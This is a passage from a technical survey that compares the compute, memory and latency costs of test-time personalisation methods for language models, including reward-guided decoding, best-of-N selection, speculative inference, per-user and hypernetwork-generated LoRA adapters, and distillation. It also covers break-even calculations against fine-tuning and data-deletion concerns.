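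Nearly all of that time goes into running the two models, so improving the reward can add very little. Wang and colleagues calculate a threshold for each prompt, then push rewards above it towards a fixed maximum and rewards below it towards zero. This counteracts a reference model that strongly favors answers the user dislikes. The adjustment adds 0.27 milliseconds per token, or about 0.03 seconds per answer. It raised ARGS's average reward by 0.10 to 0.32 on four tests, and GPT-4 rated the new answers better than or equal to those of ordinary ARGS in 59% to 75% of comparisons.

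Memory limits how many answers a server can write in parallel. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a reward model of the same size takes up another 16. REAR and self-judging need no separate reward model because the model that writes the answers also scores them. Each unfinished answer also needs memory for its keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B uses 128 kilobytes per token, so 16 answers of 320 tokens each need about 0.7 gigabytes, and 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each need about 8. Steering with a second language model, as GenARM does, requires memory for both models' weights and a separate set of keys and values for each model.

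### Why studies disagree about the cost of scoring

Published measurements seem to conflict over whether scoring takes a significant share of the time. In *Test-Time Personalization*, scoring 30 candidates took 69 milliseconds, while generating one took 1,498. Zou and colleagues found that generation made up 96.5% to 99.7% of DARC's total time. But *Rethinking Personalized Generation* concludes that scoring a pool with an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about as long as generating it.

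| Study | Generator | Scorer | Time to generate | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test-Time Personalization*, headlines | 4 billion | 1.5 billion | 1,498 ms for one answer | 2.3 ms per answer |
| Zou and colleagues, up to 320 tokens | 8 billion | 8 billion | 9.5 s for the candidates | at most 0.3 s |
| *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, short texts | 7 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 0.65 s for 64 answers | 2.4 s for 64 answers |
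| *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, long answers | 7 billion | 7 to 8 billion | about 11 s for 64 answers | not given separately |

The scorer in the first row is a small model, and Zhang and He limited its input to 128 tokens. The compute needed to process a text is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model processing 1,000 tokens needs about 40 times as much compute as the scorer.

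Generation was also unusually slow in that study. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports about 10 milliseconds per short text, with a larger model on an older GPU. That figure comes from generating 64 candidates at once with vLLM, whereas the 1,498 milliseconds presumably come from a single request in slower software. If each of 30 headlines took 10 milliseconds to generate, the 69 milliseconds of scoring would be almost a fifth of the total.

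A long prompt can make scoring answers take longer than writing them. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 tokens, mostly examples of the user's past writing, and the answer is a 15-token headline. To generate 64 headlines, a server can process the prompt once and then write 960 tokens. A reward model that reprocesses the prompt with every headline has to process 64 × 1,015 tokens, or about 65,000. With 300-token answers, the generator handles about 20,000 tokens in total and the reward model about 83,000. Processing existing text is faster per token than writing new text, but that advantage shrinks when the generator writes many answers at once.

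Much of this repeated reading is avoidable. A reward model that reads the prompt before the answer could use prefix caching to process the shared part once. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* ran its reward models on general-purpose software in batches of 32 and its generator on vLLM, and attributes part of the difference to this.

The figures for DARC are harder to explain. Scoring 16 rewordings took 3.2% of 9.8 seconds, or 0.31 seconds. If the reward model had scored 16 rewordings of all 16 candidates, it would have processed 256 texts at 1.2 milliseconds each. Reward models of about the same size averaged 37 milliseconds per text in the other study, and a different GPU is unlikely to make a thirtyfold difference. The reported time fits 16 rewordings of a single answer much better, at 20 milliseconds each. At that rate, scoring 16 candidates and eight rewordings of each would take 2.9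 seconds, or nearly a quarter of the total.

The REAR timings also suggest that a large scorer adds substantial time. Best-of-16 took 2.80 seconds of machine time with REAR and 4.70 seconds with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. The extra 1.90 seconds is 40% of the longer time, and the reward model's full share must be higher because the 2.80 seconds include REAR's own scoring. A small scorer therefore adds relatively little time, as does a large one when the answers are long and the prompt is short. But personalisation often combines a long profile in the prompt with a short answer.

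Using a language model to compare candidates can take even longer. The knockout tournament in *Test-Time Personalization* took 1.63 seconds to select one of 30 headlines, about 33 times as long as the trained reward model took, and its choices were no better than chance.

### Ways to save time

The simplest way to save time is to sample fewer answers, since each additional answer adds less to the expected reward. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-4 gives 58% of the gain of best-of-16 with a quarter of the samples.

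A faster scorer saves only scoring time. The ranker in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* scores 64 candidates in 0.098 milliseconds and uses 0.93 gibibytes of memory, compared with 2.4 seconds and about 21 gibibytes for the large reward models. The ranker's figures apply only if it gets its hidden states from the generator without extra computation. The paper's code recomputes them in a separate pass, which takes 0.13 seconds. Even with this pass, the ranker reduces the total time for short texts from about 3.0 seconds to 0.8. For long answers, generation alone takes about 11 seconds, which a faster scorer does not reduce.

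The ranker can also steer a single answer, which saves the time needed to generate the pool. At the default threshold, it intervenes at 4% to 39% of tokens, depending on the data set. Each intervention requires a small calculation that adds little to the time needed to generate a token. However, the earlier results showed that the interventions themselves had little effect on the score.

Speculative rejection, a method from 2024, saves computation by scoring candidate answers while they are still incomplete and stopping the worst ones. It uses the freed memory for the rest. If a server starts 16 answers of 300 tokens each, drops eight after 75 tokens, and drops four more after 150, it generates 2,400 tokens instead of 4,800. The user waits about as long as before, since the surviving answers still have to reach their full length. The method may also discard an answer that starts badly but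 ends well, because it scores unfinished text.

Cascade reward sampling (CARDS) calls the reward model less often by scoring short segments instead of single tokens. If a 128-token answer has eight segments and the language model needs three attempts at each, the reward model computes 24 scores, compared with 1,280 for ARGS. However, the language model has to generate 384 tokens to keep 128.

A small model can also do some of the writing. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, which gives the large model's own distribution in less time. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, extend this idea to the tilted distribution. Their method, GSI, builds an answer one reasoning step at a time:

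1. The small model writes n versions of the next step, stopping at a blank line.
2. A reward model scores each version, and the large model computes how probable it is.
3. GSI picks one version at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β) · π_large/π_small.
4. If r + β · log(π_large/π_small) is below a threshold for that version, GSI discards all n. The large model then writes n new ones, and GSI picks among those with probability proportional to exp(r/β).
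5. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

The ratio in the third step corrects for the difference between the two models. Suppose the small model gives steps A and B a probability of 50% each, while the large model gives them 80% and 20%. The rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1. If the pool contains one of each, their weights are 1.6 and 1.09, so GSI picks A 60% of the time, which matches A's probability under the large model's tilted distribution.

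In tests on mathematics and science problems, GSI cut latency by up to 28%. The small models had 1.5 or 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 7 or 14 billion. GSI was more accurate than soft best-of-N with the small model alone, and in some settings it also beat soft best-of-N with the large model. The tests needed considerable memory because each of the three models ran on a separate GPU.

Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the threshold in the fourth step, GSI's choice of each step comes as close as one likes to the tilted distribution as n grows. The required n can be very large. For rewards between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of at most 0.1 is certain if

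n ≥ (A · exp(2/β) − 1) / (exp(0.1) − 1)

where A is the average of (π_large/π_small)² over the small model's samples. With A = 2, that means 131 samples per step for β = 1, and about nine billion for β = 0.1. The formula describes the worst case, so much smaller pools can still work well.

The experiments did not test personal preferences, and GSI may be harder to apply to them because it needs a reward model that can score each step. The opening paragraph of an email may be too little to predict whether the user will like the whole email. Speculative methods can also lose their speed advantage on a busy server. Geuter and colleagues cite a test in which a modern version of speculative decoding processed up to 50% fewer tokens per second than the large model alone when batches were large.

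### What a commercial service has to provide

Every method works on an open model that one runs oneself. With a commercial service, the choice depends on what its interface returns and accepts:

| What the interface must allow | Methods that can then use it |
|---|---|
| Sending a prompt and receiving text | Preference text, best-of-N with an outside scorer, DARC, TPO, TSAN, TMPC, PerFine, UserAlign |
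| Continuing a partly written answer | QAlign |
| Reading the log-probabilities of a text that the customer supplies | REAR with best-of-N |
| Reading the full logits and changing them before each token | GenARM, MATO, Linear Alignment, Amulet |
| Reading hidden states during generation | Steering with the small ranker |

Providers can set different limits for different models and change them at any time, so customers can safely assume only that a commercial service accepts a prompt and returns text. The methods in the first row need no other access to the service, although most also need a reward model or another scorer that the customer runs elsewhere.

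A service that returns log-probabilities may still not return the ones a method needs. If it reports them only for newly generated tokens, REAR cannot rescore a finished answer with the preference removed from the prompt. Tree search with REAR also requires the service to continue partial answers.

An open model could sometimes supply probabilities or hidden states when a closed model's are unavailable. For REAR, it could process the closed model's answers with and without the preference and compute the score from its own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested REAR only with the probabilities of the model that wrote the answers, so it is unclear how well this would work. The same approach could work for the small ranker, because the code for *Rethinking Personalized Generation* already computes the hidden states in a separate pass over the finished text, which could come from any model.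 The ranker would probably need new training on the closed model's answers.

Steering with full logits has no similar workaround. ARGS needs only the ten most probable tokens at each position, so in principle a service could support it by listing these and letting the customer choose the next one. But each token would require its own request. At 0.2 seconds per request, a 300-token answer would take a minute, plus the reward model's time.

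Best-of-N avoids these delays but can be expensive. A service that bills by the token charges for all 16 answers, including the 15 that the user never sees. If the interface returns only one answer per request, the service may also charge for the prompt 16 times, which adds the most to the bill when the prompt contains a long user profile.

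## How test-time adaptation compares with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning costs a lot once and then adds little or nothing to the cost of each answer. Test-time methods avoid most of the initial cost but do extra work for every query. Fine-tuning therefore becomes cheaper after

number of queries = training cost ÷ extra test-time cost per query

If fine-tuning takes as much computation as 1,000 ordinary answers, and best-of-16 writes 15 extra answers per query, the two methods will have used about the same amount of extra computation after 67 queries. A test-time method may also need preparation, such as training a reward model, and that computation is subtracted from the fine-tuning total before dividing by 15. This comparison covers only computation, so it settles the choice only when both methods serve the user about equally well.

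### Preference training for a 70-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues estimated the compute required by TPO and DPO for the 70-billion-parameter model on which they compared the two methods. DPO training on 64,000 examples took about 72,840 PFLOPs (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), while TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, so training uses as much compute as answering about 7,800 queries with TPO. They describe TPO as using less than 0.01% of the compute needed for training. The correct figure is 0.013%, but either percentage compares a single query with a training run that serves every later query. A service answering 10,000 queries a day with TPO would use as much compute as the DPO training run within the first day, while one person asking ten questions a day would take more than two years to use that much.

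The estimate is rough. The DPO model also has to generate an answer, which takes up to 0.57 PFLOPs for 4,096 tokens. Subtracting this from TPO's compute per query raises the break-even point to about 8,300 queries. The training figure also doesn't seem to include sampling five answers to each prompt for the training data. At 500 tokens per answer, this would add about 22,400 PFLOPs, or another 2,400 queries. The training figure is also about what one 2,048-token text per example would require, but DPO reads two answers, so the true figure may be up to twice as high. On the other hand, processors do arithmetic less efficiently when generating text token by token than during training. If TPO ran at a quarter of the efficiency of training, the break-even point would fall to about 2,000 queries. The plausible range is therefore roughly 2,000 to 20,000 queries, which is small for a shared service.

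The calculation applies separately to each preference, because TPO can switch to a different reward model for the next query, while DPO would need a new training run. If a service offered ten fine-tuned versions of the model, each would have to receive several thousand queries before DPO used less compute than TPO.

### A small adapter for one user

Training a per-user adapter can take less time than generating extra candidates at test time. *Test-Time Personalization* measured 59 milliseconds per training example for a LoRA on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Best-of-30 needs 29 extra headlines, which take 43 seconds if generated one after another at 1,498 milliseconds each. The adapter could be trained on about 740 examples in that time.

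The 30 users in the headline task had about 800 headlines each. If the adapter trains on 80% of them, one pass through the data takes 38 seconds, less than the extra time for a single best-of-30 query. Sampling takes much less time at the batched speed of 10 milliseconds per short text reported in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*.

| How the server generates headlines | Extra time per best-of-30 query | Training examples in the same time | Queries that cost as much as one pass | Queries that cost as much as three passes |
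|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, 1,498 ms each | 43.4 s | about 740 | 1 | 3 |
| In a batch, 10 ms each | 0.29 s | 5 | 130 | 390 |

Even with batching, sampling takes more total time than training and using an adapter after a few hundred queries. This comparison still overstates the advantage of sampling, because the selector in *Test-Time Personalization* needs a reward model for each user. The paper points out that the reward model trains three times faster per example, at 19 milliseconds, but its examples are candidate answers, and each headline in the user's history produces many of them. With up to 3,000 examples per user and 80% of them used for training, one pass takes 46 seconds, and the maximum of 15 passes takes 11 minutes. Generating the 3,000 candidates beforehand takes another 30 seconds in batches or 75 minutes one by one.

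A per-user selector may therefore need more compute than an adapter both to prepare and to use, in which case the adapter saves compute from the first query. The selector doesn't save storage either, because each user's reward model has about 4.6 million trained weights, which take up about 9 megabytes at 16-bit precision. A ranker shared by all users, like the one in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, needs no preparation for each user, but the language model still has to generate a pool of answers for every query.

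### Which one writes better answers

Selection does not produce clearly better answers than fine-tuning, so its extra computation still matters. In *Test-Time Personalization*, selection overtook per-user adapters on three of the five tasks. On headlines, however, the adapted generator's average answer was much better than the ordinary generator's, and oracle selection also scored higher when choosing from the adapted generator's answers.

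A service can also combine the two methods by sampling several answers from the adapted model and selecting among them. This improved the headlines further, but by less than selection did with the ordinary generator. One reason is that the reward model was trained on the ordinary generator's headlines, and the adapted model's headlines were less like that training data. Retraining the reward model on the new headlines might help. The paper's scaling law suggests a second reason. A better generator's answers differ less in quality, so selecting among them brings less improvement.

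The comparison between adapters and selection depends partly on the measure. The selector learned to predict ROUGE, which was also the test score, while an adapter learns to predict the user's next token. Better next-token prediction does not always raise ROUGE, as Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. They trained a small model to use examples of a user's Reddit posts. Given such examples, it predicted the user's words better than a model with no personal information, but its ROUGE-1 score was lower (23.1 compared with 26.7). Part of the selector's advantage may therefore come from being trained to predict the test score.

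A fair comparison would also let each method use its best temperature. *Test-Time Personalization* uses a high temperature, which suits a pool of candidates, but an adapter that writes a single answer doesn't need variety. When generating paper titles, Augenstein and colleagues got the highest ROUGE scores with greedy decoding, whichever method they used.

### Serving many adapters from one model

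Per-user adapters can share one base model, but running many of them at once takes extra work. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that a single adapter doesn't slow the model down, because the server can add the adapter's matrix BA to the original weights in advance.

This doesn't work when a server answers many users in one batch, because each needs different weights. The server instead keeps the adapters separate and computes, for user u,

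W₀x + B_u(A_u x)

The server can process the first term for all users together, and only the second differs between users. With the rank-8 adapter from the earlier example, the second term adds only 0.4% to the number of multiplications. The actual slowdown is larger because the server has to fetch many small matrices and run many small operations, which GPUs do inefficiently.

*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that typical systems keep thousands of adapters in memory and use specialised GPU code to process requests for different adapters together. This adds latency, which can force the systems to accept fewer requests. In the paper's example, each adapter takes 2 gigabytes, or about 1% of the model's size, so 500 take a terabyte. Personal adapters can be far smaller. The smallest that Augenstein and colleagues made for a 1-billion-parameter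 model have 630,000 weights, or 1.3 megabytes, so a terabyte would hold nearly 800,000 of them.

Switching between a few adapters slows a model only slightly. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested three adapters on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and found no significant loss of speed. On one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, throughput rose from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second as the number of simultaneous requests grew from 16 to 64.

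*LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM's throughput falls as the number of different adapters in use rises, because each decoding step takes longer. To limit the slowdown, it skips some of the adapter computations and runs only as much GPU work as the remaining ones need. With 128 adapters on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 150 requests arriving per second, the system completed about 126 per second. Skipping adapter computations could make answers less personal.

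Large models add another problem because they run on several GPUs. *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) notes that vLLM's default method repeats part of each adapter's storage and computation on every GPU. Splitting those parts across GPUs saves memory but normally requires the GPUs to exchange data. The paper's method avoids this exchange by restricting the adapter's matrices to separate blocks, so each GPU can work on its own block.

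These slowdowns are small compared with those from sampling multiple responses. Even if adapters halved a server's throughput, they would reduce its capacity about as much as best-of-2 does.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

P2P, mentioned earlier, generates each user's adapter instead of training it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, describe three steps:

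1. The language model summarises the user's history, and the system adds a few past items that resemble the current question.
2. An embedding model turns this profile into a vector.
3. A small network, called a hypernetwork, reads the vector together with a label for one weight matrix in the language model. It outputs the adapter matrices A and B for that position, and does the same for every other position.

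To train the hypernetwork, the researchers attached the adapters it generated to the frozen language model and measured how well the model predicted what the users wrote next. They used the prediction errors to update only the hypernetwork and its labels.

Training took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours. Generating an adapter then took 0.57 seconds, compared with 20.44 seconds to train a LoRA for one user. The paper's break-even point of 1,450 users is based on a slightly faster alternative to LoRA. For LoRA itself, the break-even point is about 1,370 users.

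The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Accuracy is the average over three classification tasks, and ROUGE-L is the average over six writing tasks.

| Method | Preparation per user | Time per query | Accuracy | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | none | 32 ms | 0.505 | 0.207 |
| Retrieved items in the prompt | none | 45 ms | 0.507 | 0.216 |
| Profile in the prompt | summary | 67 ms | 0.565 | 0.214 |
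| Full history in the prompt | none | 462 ms | 0.575 | 0.224 |
| Trained adapter | 20.44 s | 36 ms | 0.568 | 0.221 |
| Generated adapter (P2P) | summary + 0.57 s | 40 ms | 0.580 | 0.244 |

The break-even rule also applies to prompting. A trained adapter saves 426 milliseconds per query compared with putting the full history in the prompt, so it breaks even after 48 queries. Compared with putting a profile in the prompt, it saves only 31 milliseconds per query and breaks even after about 660. Prefix caching would make the prompting methods faster and raise both break-even points.

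The generated adapter's lead over the trained adapter in writing comes entirely from tweets, where it scored 0.437 and the trained adapter scored 0.305. Both averaged 0.205 on the other five writing tasks. The trained adapter also did worse than the unpersonalised model on tweets and Reddit posts, so training on one user's history can make answers worse.

The reported 40 milliseconds per query may also be too low, because it presumably leaves out the time needed to make an adapter. The full version of P2P uses past items that resemble the current question, so it needs a new adapter for each question. At 0.57 seconds each, this would take longer than processing the full history. An adapter made from the summary alone can serve every question. In a test on users unlike those in the training data, this version had an accuracy of 0.562, compared with 0.581 for the full version, and its ROUGE-L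 was nearly the same.

It is unclear how much of P2P's benefit comes from personalisation. On the same unusual users, accuracy fell only from 0.581 to 0.570 with what the paper calls a random user profile. With shuffled profiles it fell to 0.535, about the same as without personalisation. Tan and colleagues emphasise the shuffled-profile result, but the random-profile result suggests that some of the improvement comes from learning the task.

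Augenstein and colleagues at Google found clearer evidence of personalisation in small models intended for phones. Their hypernetwork reuses the phone's own language model to turn eight examples of the user's writing into a vector. The baseline is one adapter trained on all users. The table shows ROUGE-1 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and, in brackets, the share of users who did better than with the baseline.

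| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everyone | 33.1 | 26.7 | 41.2 |
| User's examples in the prompt | 32.6 (37%) | 23.1 (3%) | 41.0 (47%) |
| Trained per-user adapter | 33.3 (60%) | 26.8 (60%) | 41.3 (50%) |
| Generated per-user adapter | 34.1 (77%) | 27.7 (79%) | 41.7 (55%) |

When the hypernetwork received another user's examples, its score on Amazon reviews fell from 34.1 to 31.9, below that of the adapter shared by all users. This drop shows that the hypernetwork was using information about the individual. Each trained adapter had only eight examples and two training steps, so it had little chance to do well. This setup is realistic for a new user, but the results are weak evidence about someone with hundreds of past texts.

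A hypernetwork learns from other people, so it may fail for a user who resembles none of them. Augenstein and colleagues expect such a user to need ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues' results on unusual users only partly support this. Trained adapters predicted product ratings with a smaller average error (0.198 stars, compared with 0.258), but generated adapters did better on average in classification and writing. P2P improved little with more training users, but it did improve with more varied ones.

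### Training best-of-N into the weights

Distillation trains a model to write at the first attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected. *BOND* (2024) derives the target from the best-of-N probabilities given earlier. If the model practically never writes the same answer twice, the target is

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · N · F(y)^(N−1)

where F(y) is the share of ordinary answers that score no higher than y. With N = 16, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as probable as before. An answer that beats 90% of the others becomes 3.3 times as probable, and a middling one almost disappears. Once the model has learned this distribution, one sample does the work of 16.

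*Faster WIND* (2024) gives the compute needed to draw N samples for each query as the reason for distillation. But creating the training data also takes compute. In the simplest version, the developer samples N answers to each training prompt and trains on the best, so sampling for 10,000 prompts takes as much compute as answering 10,000 queries with best-of-N. Distillation therefore suits a preference that many users share better than one specific to a single user, who may never ask that many questions.

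*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation can only make the model as good as best-of-N with the original model. More rounds can improve it further. If each round worked perfectly with N = 4, the second would reach best-of-16 and the third best-of-64. Because the rounds use the same reward model, they can also lead to over-optimisation. A developer who notices this with ordinary best-of-N can lower N for the next query, but with a distilled model they have to retrain it or restore an earlier copy of its weights.

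The same paper describes an alternative, which is to train the model for use with best-of-N. The training aims to improve the answer that selection returns rather than every individual answer. This may produce better results than either technique alone, but the service has to pay for both the training and N samples per query.

### Starting, updating and undoing

The methods also differ in how soon a new user gets an adapted answer:

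| Method | What it needs from the user | Preparation before the first adapted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference text | a sentence | none |
| Shared ranker | a profile of any length | none |
| Generated adapter | a profile or a few examples | about half a second, plus any summary |
| Trained adapter | past writing | 20 seconds or more |
| Per-user reward model | long history | several minutes |

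A method that accepts a short history may still work poorly with one. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, the shared ranker's selected answers had a ROUGE-L of 0.410 on tweets for users with fewer than ten past items and 0.446 for users with 50 to 99. On paper titles, the score was 0.369 for users with 25 to 49 items and 0.410 for those with at least 100. On news headlines, however, scores were lower for the users with the most history. The groups contain different people, so some groups' texts may have been easier to match.

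Fine-tuning takes more compute when preferences change, because training has to be repeated. If a trained adapter needs 48 queries to save as much compute as its training used, retraining it every 20 queries gives no net saving. Preference text can change between messages, and a generated adapter can be replaced in about half a second.

All of these methods are easy to undo if the developer plans for it. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. After full fine-tuning, the developer needs a saved copy of the old weights to do the same.

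Deleting a user's data can be harder after fine-tuning. A service can delete both preference text and a private adapter as files, but it has to remember to delete the adapter too. Tan and colleagues warn that someone could reverse-engineer an adapter to learn sensitive information about the user. A per-user reward model raises the same concern, even though the language model's weights don't change.

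Deleting a person's profile does not remove the influence of their writing on a hypernetwork or shared ranker it helped train. Retraining P2P's hypernetwork without that person would take another seven and a half hours. Augenstein and colleagues recommend training on real users' data inside protected hardware, and suggest adding differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect the result. They have not yet tested how this would affect quality. Running the hypernetwork on the user's own device keeps new profiles private but doesn't protect the people whose data trained it.

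Fine-tuning can also make a model forget, or get worse at tasks outside the training data. A frozen model cannot forget in this sense, but a test-time method can still impair it while active, as Linear Alignment's lower reading-comprehension score showed. The experiments with personal adapters are little help in measuring forgetting because they test users on the same kind of task that the adapters learned. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover one task per user. Researchers would have to test each adapter on other tasks too, for example to see whether one trained on someone's headlines makes the model worse at answering their medical questions.
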